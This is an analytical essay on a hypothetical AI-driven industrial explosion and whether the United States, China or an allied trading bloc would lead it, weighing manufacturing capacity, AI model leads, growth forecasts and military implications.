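# Manufacturing capacity and who would lead an AI-driven industrial explosion

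## What an industrial explosion is and what leading one would mean

An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical output (steel, machines, power plants, vehicles, weapons) that becomes possible once AI and robots replace human labor and can build more of themselves. It is hypothetical, since no country has yet run its industry without people. Those who think it likely expect output to double in a year or so, whereas today a doubling takes a few decades. A country that achieved this growth well before others might gain economic and military power that its rivals could not match. The United States and China are the obvious candidates, but they have different strengths, so people who expect an industrial explosion still disagree about who would lead it.

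### Why workers set the pace today

A company that wants to double its output can buy a second set of machines, but it also has to find people to run them. One company can hire them away from others, but a whole country can't, so past a certain point its extra machines would stand idle. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives this as the reason modern economies put so little into expansion. They consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out capital goods (the machines, buildings and equipment used to make other things). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, similarly says that although automation has gone on for a long time, production has always needed both people and machines, so adding machines alone has never produced explosive growth.

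Robots could change this because they are capital goods, so factories can make more of them. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, considers a $30,000 robot that does the job of a worker paid $30 an hour. Running day and night, the robot does about $5,000 of work a week and pays for itself in six weeks. At that rate of return, investors would put large sums into building robots, which would then staff more factories.

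The calculation assumes a robot as capable as the person it replaces, and none yet exists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written in March 2025, likened the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Binder's answer is that the missing part is control, which AI would supply. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through them, so a machine with competent guidance can do skilled work. That seems right, but Binder also notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. The record is therefore weaker evidence of how quickly and cheaply such machines would work on an ordinary factory floor.

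*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes an array of factories in which machines make parts for other machines. The array also includes mines, power stations and chip plants, and it can copy itself only as a whole. No one in this debate imagines a single robot building a copy of itself. Many of the machines would look nothing like people, although the early ones might, since most existing equipment has handles and controls made for human hands.

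### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar, both at Forethought, divide the process into three stages. They call their work a rough research note, so their numbers are best treated as rough.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. This requires AI good enough to plan and advise, but no new robots. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch each task and offer advice on the spot, redesign the workflow of a whole plant, and coordinate large projects as they change. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. They multiply three gains: a factor of about two from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, about three from running ordinary firms as well as the top ones, and another two from moving people out of desk jobs that AI has taken over and into manual work.

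The tenfold figure looks high. All three factors concern labor and management, but a steel mill with better-directed workers still has the same furnaces, and twice as many workers would not produce twice as much without more equipment. The stage still matters for the contest between countries, because such a gain multiplies the output of the factories and workers a country already has.

Fully autonomous robot factories come next. People would leave physical work gradually, keeping the tasks they did best until robots surpassed them at those too. From then on, the key measure is the doubling time, which is how long it takes the number of robots (and eventually total output) to double. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology but plentiful AI labor, the early doubling time would be around one year in one passage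 and "a few years" in another. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each had periods of doubling about every two years, so at least the slower figure has precedents.

Growth would then speed up, because products get cheaper as producers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar had no reliable data on this effect for robots, so they used data from the chemical, energy and hardware industries. They concluded that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

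The last stage is nanotechnology, meaning much smaller and faster machinery. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, and fruit flies, which have brains and fairly complex behavior, double in days. If engineers could build tiny machines that reproduced that fast and could also make everything else, physical output might double in days or weeks. This stage is by far the most speculative. It may also matter least to who leads, since a country that had grown at the second-stage pace for several years longer than its rivals would already be far ahead.

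Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin later than the intelligence explosion, the rapid improvement of AI by AI. AI can learn office work from the documents and recordings it leaves behind, but data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. A developer can also run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it exists, while factories would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even after someone perfected one. There would therefore be a gap between having the best AI and having the robots, and much of the argument over who would lead is about what happens in that gap.

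### The maximum growth rate

An automated economy's maximum growth rate is how fast it could grow if it put everything it made back into making more. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it. The rate depends on how much steel, power and machinery each industry needs to produce a unit of output, and on how fast its equipment wears out. Dividing 0.69 by the yearly growth rate gives the doubling time in years. An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in about 28 years, and one growing at 69% (compounded continuously) doubles in one year.

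Binder used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double at most about once a year. That rate assumes an economy already built around heavy industry. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, from the technical series behind Binder's essay, estimates that energy production would first double roughly four years after full automation.

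### What "leading" can mean

Leading an industrial explosion can mean three different things. A country could lead by starting first, which means being the first where automated production grows without being limited by the supply of workers. It could also lead by having the largest output at a given date, such as five years after the start, or by having the most usable military power, meaning weapons and forces its government could use against a rival. A different country could lead in each sense, so a forecast about one is only partly informative about the others.

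The country that starts an industrial explosion may not be the one that produces the most. A country with the best AI might have the first self-expanding factories but build new ones slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* reports that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, and sometimes only six to nine, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. When output can double in a year, taking an extra year to build each factory is a serious disadvantage. The share of output that a country reinvests also matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that authoritarian states might grow faster because they can hold down consumption, or because they care less about environmental rules, and that power could then shift away from democracies, perhaps decisively. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a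 podcast conversation from January 2026, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether such a state could become the dominant industrial power even if a rival reached human-level AI first.

Who leads also depends on the date, because when economies grow at different speeds, the one ahead after two years may be behind after six. Anyone who predicts that a country will "win" on output should give a date, but many do not.

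Military power follows output more closely, though not perfectly. Binder argues that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, would need no workers to build its arsenal and would need ever fewer soldiers to use it. A small country could then outgun a populous one that still relied on human labor. Davidson and MacAskill add that a country with twice its rival's output might also pull decades ahead in technology. But a huge economy can spend its output on housing and solar panels, and converting factories to make weapons takes time. A technical breakthrough could also outweigh an advantage in quantity, and the state that made it might not be the one with the most factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a nuclear-armed state that develops missile defense so effective that it no longer fears retaliation.

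The strongest AI models are currently American, and the largest manufacturing sector is Chinese. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar split within AI development. If better software alone is enough to make AI progress take off, that would most likely happen first in the United States. If progress also depends on robots building more chip factories, countries with a strong industrial base and looser regulation, such as China and the Gulf states, may play a larger part.

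### The doubt about explosive growth

Most economists do not expect anything like this. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI industry and policy experts, skilled forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group was for US economic growth of about 2.5% a year, a little above official projections. Even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, with robots able to help in any home or factory in the world, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. The economists were very uncertain about that scenario, with ranges running from 1% to 7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

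Several of the doubters' reasons apply directly to factories. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity. Power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The American figures so far fit the doubters' view. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effect on total productivity growth still appeared small. But this is weak evidence about an economy with capable robots, because no such economy exists.

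A more theoretical objection concerns "weak links", the tasks that people must still do after machines have taken over the rest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up only when the vast majority of these tasks are automated. Jones and Tonetti modeled the economy as a collection of tasks, fitted the model to past automation and ran it forward. Their simulation produces explosive growth, but with a delay of 75 years, according to a Princeton (2026) summary. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI's abilities, yet they call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.

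In reply to the weak-links argument, Binder says that people freed from automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. If humans must still do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then someone would probably have automated the rest. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* goes further and treats slow-growth forecasts as disguised predictions that full automation will not happen. That is hard to accept as it stands, because economists in the survey gave low growth forecasts even for a world of highly capable robots. But they had been told that the scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting it into existing businesses might delay its use. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon capable machines would be widely used.

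Part of the disagreement is also about what to measure. Economists forecast GDP, which counts goods and services at their prices. Binder forecasts physical quantities and does not convert them into GDP, because goods that machines make in vast numbers become very cheap. Steel and drone production could multiply while GDP rose much more slowly, because GDP also includes child care and other services that people still provide. Physical quantities probably matter more in a contest between states. But measuring them does not answer the economists' point about slow adoption, which would hold back steel production as surely as GDP.

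If the economists are right, who leads would still matter, but less. By the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, one extra percentage point of growth a year would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. A country that made such a gain while its rival did not would noticeably shift the balance between them within a generation. But starting early would bring a smaller advantage. As Binder points out, if two economies of equal size double every year, a two-year head start gives one four times the output of the other. At 5% growth, the same head start gives it at most about a tenth more output, and the factories that a country already has would matter much more.

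## The view that the country with the most factories wins

According to the view that favors China, having the best AI matters less than having somewhere to use it. The argument is usually made in pieces, but it comes down to four claims:

1. When one country makes an advance in AI, others get it or match it within months, or at most a year or two.
2. Once thinking is cheap, output depends on what is still scarce, which is machines, energy and suppliers.
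3. Those take years to build.
4. The country that already has them will therefore be the first to turn AI into economic and military power, even if the AI was invented elsewhere.

### Why cheap thinking would make factories more valuable

Economists call two things complements when having more of one makes the other more useful. A brilliant pump designer is worth more to a company with a foundry than to a company without one. If AI gave every country as many engineers as it wanted, no country would stand out for its engineering, and the gains would go to whoever owned the foundries, power plants and parts makers. In *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Anoosh Kumar similarly argues that AI's impact will depend on what it can build, and that it builds through robots.

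The logic seems sound, but it doesn't show which complement will be scarcest. Ryan Fedasiuk, a China specialist who discussed the question on the podcast Faster, Please!, thinks computing power will be central to industrial competition. If he is right, the United States has more of one of the scarce inputs.

### Robots and the speed of trial and error

*America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, by the semiconductor analysis firm SemiAnalysis, makes the case most bluntly. It argues that only China is in a position to automate its industry fully, and that the United States would face "an existential threat" if China did so alone. Because robots can work in any industry, the country that first had robots building robots would pull ahead in textiles and electronics too.

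SemiAnalysis expects China to be first because companies there can build, test and rebuild hardware quickly. Its main example is the consumer drone. GoPro, an American camera company, had its products made mostly in China, Malaysia and Japan, so each new version of its drone took several weeks to make and ship back for testing. Its Chinese competitor DJI was based in Shenzhen and could get almost any part from a local factory within hours. In 2016 DJI's drone was $100 cheaper than GoPro's, its battery lasted 50% longer, and it could already avoid obstacles. GoPro recalled its drone because some units lost power in use, and later left the drone business. DJI now has over 80% of the world market for commercial drones.

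This is good evidence that designers benefit from being near their suppliers. It is weaker evidence about countries, since GoPro also used Chinese factories but had no engineers near them.

SemiAnalysis also estimates that a standard robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China, and says that even parts labeled as American rely heavily on Chinese components and materials. It describes a Xiaomi plant that makes a smartphone every second with no workers, and a plant in Guangdong where robots help to build a new robot every half hour. A director there hopes to cut that to a minute. But both plants run fixed routines in settings where nothing is allowed to vary. They show great skill in manufacturing, which the argument depends on, but they don't show that robots will soon be able to cope with an ordinary workplace.

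### The "fast follow" strategy

Some observers think the Chinese government is already acting on this view. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), divides the AI race into compute (chips in data centers), the models that companies train on them, and the applications of those models. He estimates that America has ten times as much compute as China, which amounts to a lead of one to two years, and that its lead in models follows from this. He thinks China is most likely to lead in applications, because it is already better at most kinds of advanced manufacturing and at building infrastructure.

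The strategy, which some observers call "fast follow", starts with an effort to catch up in chip production, which Chinese planners expect to take ten years. Until then, China would use smuggled chips and stolen technology to keep its models one to two years behind America's instead of four or five. It would also use those weaker models wherever it could, in humanoid robots, drones and missile targeting. China would win with weaker models if the better American ones were still mostly answering questions in data centers.

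Alexander does not think this would work if AI became superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. If American models reached superintelligence first, a Chinese lead in robots and drones would look less impressive. On this account, Chinese planners accept the risk because most of them don't expect superintelligence. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI, similarly described a Chinese AI community more interested in practical uses than in an intelligence explosion in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. This is fairly thin evidence of a national strategy, and Alexander notes that the account comes mostly from personal conversations.

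The strategy also depends on chips, which are needed to run AI as well as to train it, so a country short of them may struggle to put AI into millions of machines. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. How much this matters depends on how much intelligence factory work needs. Modest chips might be enough for a model that only guides a welding arm but not for one that redesigns a whole supply chain.

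### What the Chinese government has committed to

China's official plans support the part of this account about applications. The State Council (2025), in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, counts "a complete industrial system" among the country's advantages and calls for AI at every stage of industry, from design to production and service. It also promises "patient capital" and more tolerance for failed experiments. The best-known target is for new smart devices and AI agents to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. This target is a poor guide to how automated China's factories will be, because smart devices include phones, cars and wearables, and the country could get most of the way there through consumer goods.

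A plan for manufacturing followed in January 2026 from the industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other agencies. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets goals for 2027: three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing, 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical uses for others to copy. It also calls for model production lines for humanoid robots and for using the robots first in typical factory settings. Local governments have their own targets. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai unveils 'AI + Manufacturing' plan* (2025) promises AI upgrades at 3,000 manufacturers by 2027, and Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for “Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing”* (2026) promises an AI diagnostic for every industrial firm above a certain size by the same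 year.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, takes the same direction. It aims to move new technologies from laboratories onto factory floors, according to Xinhua's *China's five-year blueprint set to fast-track tech adoption on factory floor* (2026). Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026) describes the plan as a bet on technology instead of consumption. According to the International Energy Agency's summary, *15th Five Year Plan* (2026), the plan also sets a target of more than 7% growth in research spending and promotes "embodied intelligence", AI that works through robots and other machines. The defense publisher Janes reports a military emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems.

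The idea that China accepts being behind in models has less support. China's State Council also wants breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, and the eight agencies behind MIIT's plan want a secure supply of core AI technologies by 2027, on a scale among the largest in the world. Chinese leaders may privately expect to lag for a decade, but these plans contain no such admission. The targets also don't amount to a plan for an industrial explosion. Most aim to help existing factories run better, which is closer to the stage in which AI directs human workers than to factories that build more factories.

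### Would an authoritarian state have an advantage?

After Davidson and MacAskill discussed whether an authoritarian state could win the industrial race without the best AI, Forethought returned to the question in an episode announced in its *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026. In it, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discussed whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth, partly because SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity.

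Besides holding down consumption to invest more, an authoritarian government might approve mines, power lines and factories faster, and it might overrule the people who stood to lose from automation. Alexander thinks China could override worries about job losses and intellectual property more easily than America could. Alexander cites Colorado's AI Act of 2024 as an example of what slows adoption in a democracy. Under the act, schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions must assess it for discrimination every year, notify everyone it might affect and offer them an appeal. Rules like these apply to thousands of users, some of whom may decide that AI isn't worth the trouble.

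This advantage is easy to overstate. The Chinese government also worries about jobs. The State Council's AI Plus plan directs AI toward dangerous work and jobs that are hard to fill, and steers innovation toward fields likely to create employment. Regulation might also slow a democracy less than people fear. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder says the estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation, and argues that competition would make it hard for any country to choose slow growth. But this is an estimate of how fast a regulated economy could grow, and voters might still block the projects that growth depends on.

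The main reply is that governments that direct a lot of investment also waste a lot of it. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, describe a "vicious cycle" of weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation, and conclude that China cannot lead an AI-based industrial revolution. Kumar's more admiring account for CSIS includes some of the same facts. Chinese provinces compete to attract robot makers, Guangdong alone has pledged around $130 billion to replace workers with machines, and China has more than 740,000 registered robotics companies, most of which can't succeed. Kumar sees the duplication as necessary for finding a few winners, which the government then backs heavily.

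Waste on this scale could cancel out the advantage of a high investment rate. A country that invested half its output but wasted half of that would expand no faster than one that invested a quarter and wasted nothing. However, people have underestimated China for similar reasons before. According to Asialink's *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, many Western scholars once thought authoritarian rule was incompatible with innovation and expected China to remain a copycat. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) now lists electric vehicles, clean energy, commercial drones and high-speed rail among the industries where Chinese firms are competitive or dominant.

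Guo and Xu's point about weak demand also applies much less to an industrial explosion. Today, a factory with no customers is a waste of money. If AI and robots made rapid expansion possible, other factories would be the main customers, and spare plant would be useful wherever its owners could convert it. Poor choices would still be a problem, because officials who backed the wrong technology could lose years and might have no consumers to show them their mistake.

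### Whether AI spreads faster than a country can build factories

The argument depends mostly on whether China can get advanced AI faster than America can build an industrial base comparable to China's. Suppose China gets the AI it needs a year after America does, and America takes five years to build that base. China would then have far more machines for AI to run during most of that period. If America instead kept its AI to itself for five years and built the base in three, China's existing factories would give it much less of an advantage.

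Factories are slow to build at present. Davidson and Hadshar point out that in 2022 American manufacturing produced about half as much value as its physical capital was worth, so replacing that capital would take about two years even if all the value produced went into it. They add that the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner can spread that cost over perhaps ten years. A country that wanted its new factories to pay for themselves in one year would have to charge ten times as much for their use. A country that could convert existing factories would avoid much of this expense for its first generation of robots.

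But the figures also show a weakness in the argument. If automated industry can double in a year or two, the country with fewer factories can also build more of them quickly. Existing factories would therefore help most at the start of an industrial explosion, before new ones can be built quickly.

Recent experience suggests that AI spreads quickly between countries, which favors China. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model only months after OpenAI's o1, and Alexander thinks most advances made in one country soon reach the other through imitation or theft. Some of the people most worried about superintelligence agree that secrets are hard to keep. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considers industrial espionage nearly certain, according to a summary of the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warns in *The Free World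 Must Prevail*, an essay in Situational Awareness, that China has a clear path to being competitive unless American AI companies greatly improve their security. China also needs only a model good enough to run factories, not the best one.

This could change if AI took over AI research. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would then drop sharply, because no human would know the important secrets, no human spy could join a company made up of AI systems, and the leading country would be much harder to hack. The commenter thinks a lead of a few months might then be enough for even a small nation to outgrow the rest of the world. This is plausible, but it assumes that an intelligence explosion has already begun in one country. The objection is weak if AI keeps improving through large teams of people who change jobs, publish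 papers and sell their products abroad.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), working at the research organization RAND, modeled when a country could keep an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. The model tracks the gaps between two economies in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In thousands of simulations with different assumptions, some leads faded as the technology spread, while others grew until the follower could no longer catch up. An intelligence explosion could produce a lasting lead, but so could using AI widely, learning from that use and reinvesting the gains.

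That result gives the factory view some support, because a large industrial base makes wide use possible. But it doesn't show which country would benefit, since the same process could enlarge an American lead that began with better models. The model also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labor, and its simulations show possible outcomes without estimating their likelihood. Sytsma did find that a country trying to catch up gains much more by acting while the gap is small, and that it has a better chance if the lead comes from use and reinvestment rather than an intelligence explosion.

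## The view that the country with the best AI wins

On the opposite view, a country with much better AI does not need to start with the most factories. It could build new ones before its rival caught up in AI, invent weapons that made the rival's obsolete, or keep its discoveries secret for long enough to outgrow everyone else. People often combine these arguments, but one can fail even if another holds. For example, secrecy is little use to a country that builds slowly, and a country with a good enough weapon might not need a large economy.

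### A head start in an economy that keeps doubling

The argument from time rests on Binder's claim that a country could build an automated economy almost anywhere. If machines do the work, a country doesn't need a large population, and many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. Robots and computer chips are also a small part of the total, and a tenfold increase in their cost would barely change how fast the economy grew. If location and population are such minor constraints, the starting date matters a great deal, and Binder says a two-year head start would mean four times the production.

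Binder makes the point about location to show that regulation could not stop an industrial explosion, because investment would move to wherever governments allowed the robots. He is not arguing that America would win. His argument implies an advantage for whoever starts first. That would be the country with the best AI only if the best AI leads to the first self-expanding factories, which the factory view disputes.

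The fourfold figure also applies to an economy already growing at full speed. Today's economy would take several years to double for the first time, so after two years the leader would be well short of four times its original output. A rival with plenty of machine tools would have its best chance of catching up in those early years.

### Weapons that would make older ones obsolete

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness (2024) that the quality of a country's AI could determine its military advantage. He expects superintelligence, which still does not exist, to mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human, who would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the 20- to 30-year technological lead that he credits for the rapid defeat of Iraq's army in 1991. He thinks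 a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI improved fast enough.

He believes this would hold even against a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every missile. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander similarly calls superintelligence a decisive advantage in the same sense as nuclear weapons.

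The country with the best AI would still have to manufacture the weapons its AI designs, and Aschenbrenner's own examples include millions of interceptors and billions of drones. He expects rapidly multiplying robot factories to supply them, so his argument about quality depends partly on winning the industrial race as well. He is less confident about that race than his conclusion suggests. He notes that China added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he thinks China could outbuild the United States in the largest data centers.

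New weapons must also exist in large numbers before they deter anyone. A government with one superb interceptor cannot protect its cities, and its rival knows that. While the leader builds more, the rival has time to act. Alexander points out that a country expecting its enemy to have nuclear weapons next year must either surrender or try something desperate to destroy the program. The leader is under pressure too, because it must use its advantage before the other side catches up or lose it.

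Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, doubt that AI could make a first strike on nuclear forces safe. According to Rodriguez's summary of their view in notes to a podcast interview, the main problem is that no one can test a first strike or a malware campaign against the actual target. A strike that was 95% effective would still leave the attacker facing nuclear retaliation. I find no good answer to this in Aschenbrenner's essay, which assumes that much better technology would bring near-certainty.

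Hacking is the exception because it needs no factories. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider it the most plausible way to disable a nuclear response, and American models have a large lead in it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared the best American models with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. On 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, the American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, the American models completed an average of 28.5 of 32 steps, against 17 for Kimi K3. But no one was defending the simulated network, and disabling an army is much harder.

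### Secrets when AI does the research

The factory view assumes that other countries get new AI within a year or two. Daniel Kokotajlo, the LessWrong commenter, expects leaks and spying to dry up once AI does the research. He is a former OpenAI researcher and, as Lawfare notes, now runs the AI Futures Project. He made an early version of the case in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough for complete world domination.

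In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo argues that no one gained such an advantage during the Industrial Revolution because imitators had decades to work in and an entire economy to steal from. An AI company could hoard its ideas, and rivals would have only a few years or months to get them. He admits that a company that hoards its innovations instead of selling them earns less and may lose to one that sells.

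In his comments on Davidson's essay, he also considers what would happen if AI made research in the leading country 100 times as fast. Engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. A six-month lead at that pace would equal 50 years of ordinary military progress.

Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying too, because copying is easier than inventing and can start from the finished product. He also suspected that selling and publishing spread more technology than spying does. Kokotajlo answered that followers can keep up this way only if their AI is similarly capable. In his scenario, when the leader's research is running 100 times as fast, a project six months behind still has AI that cannot match the best human researchers. Davidson accepted that such a gap could be enormous, perhaps like having 1,000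 times as many researchers who each think four times as fast.

They still disagreed about how quickly the leader could turn better AI into factories. At Davidson's early pace of about one doubling a year, other countries would have time to catch up after AI progress slowed. Kokotajlo expects the intelligence explosion and the industrial explosion to overlap. He puts the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build microscopic machines within three months at between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%. The secrecy argument is therefore strongest if factories can double in months, because a six-month secret would help the leader much less if doubling took a year.

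Kokotajlo's example of a small country was Israel. With a six-month lead, it could sell software, drugs and films abroad, spend the income on minerals and other materials, and convert its existing factories to make robots. But he partly withdrew the example as he gave it, because the United States has so much more computing power that it would probably catch up quickly. He also assumed that no one would attack Israel or impose an embargo. Davidson added that foreign suppliers with hard-to-replace skills could demand a large share of the profits, or wait and deal with a competitor.

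### How large the American lead is

Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale that adjusts for their difficulty. On that scale, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

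Then the American lead seemed to vanish. In June, Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*, reported that the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu expected China to catch up with Anthropic's best model that year. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came out the next month and beat the best American models at one kind of coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, found that the size of the gap depended heavily on the test. Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind on the popular index from the firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's scale. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was six months behind.

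In the most recent figures, from December 8, all ten of the top models on the Artificial Analysis index were American, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The gap was four points in January, but part of the increase since then comes from changes to the index, which now gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks. New American models account for the latest increase, from 12 points to 18 in a little over a month. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

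Other reports describe a near tie. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. These percentages compare scores and do not directly measure a lead in time, since two models can score within 3% of each other even if one came out half a year earlier. Most estimates of the time gap between released models fall between four and nine months.

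The lead is probably longer if it includes models that companies have not released. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and three and a half months before a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, went on general release. scaling01 used the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies to estimate that China would match Mythos Preview in late December. That is almost nine months after the announcement and about ten months after staff first had access. The ten-month figure is rough because the version that staff first used may have been weaker, and Chinese companies may have unreleased models of their own.

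### What has happened since Aschenbrenner wrote

No one has built superintelligence, so his main claim remains untested. But AI now does much more of the research that he expected it to take over. According to Huxiu, the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its Claude models has risen from under 1% to 26%. If that continues, a lead of the same number of months will mean a larger gap in ability. Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but Mowshowitz likewise said that "the months are denser now".

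Aschenbrenner was too optimistic in thinking that China could have ample computing power within a few years. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a large and growing deficit instead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

He was right that China would try to make up the difference by copying, but it has not had to rely on break-ins. CNAS describes a campaign of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. A company that sells access to its best model gives rivals a chance to do this, so keeping a lead may mean giving up some sales. Governments can also intervene. Binder notes that the United States temporarily placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release.

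The current American lead in AI is still shorter than the time it usually takes to build a factory, even in China. If output doubled every year, a seven-month head start would give a country about 50% more output than a rival of equal size, and China's industry is already larger. Unless AI progress speeds up a great deal, China could have AI as good as today's best American models before an American factory planned with those models opens.

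## The view that alliances and trade decide it

America and China both buy much of what they need from other countries, but the first two views compare them as if each had to make everything for itself. On a third view, the contest would be between groups of countries that trade with each other, and the group with the largest combined output would pull ahead. This could favor the United States if its allies, which have many factories, were willing to use them to support it.

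### Why the largest trading bloc would pull ahead

Davidson makes the case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, an August 2025 essay that he calls speculative. He assumes that growth keeps accelerating once AI and robots can produce more AI and robots. If every country follows the same path, larger economies are further along it and so grow faster. Suppose one economy is 50% larger than another. At today's growth of about 3% a year, the larger one is 14 years ahead, and it stays 14 years ahead as growth accelerates. If output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the larger economy is then 128 times the size of the other.

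That would favor the largest country, but Davidson considers four objections. One is that countries trade. Trading partners supply each other with the means to grow, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than the size of any member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else had the same AI and traded freely, the rest of the world would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already have that much. The United States might pass half on its own if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain, whose share of world output grew eightfold. According to Davidson's notes to the essay, an eightfold rise in American output would give it 72% of the world total if other countries' output stayed the same. The same rise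 in China would give it two-thirds.

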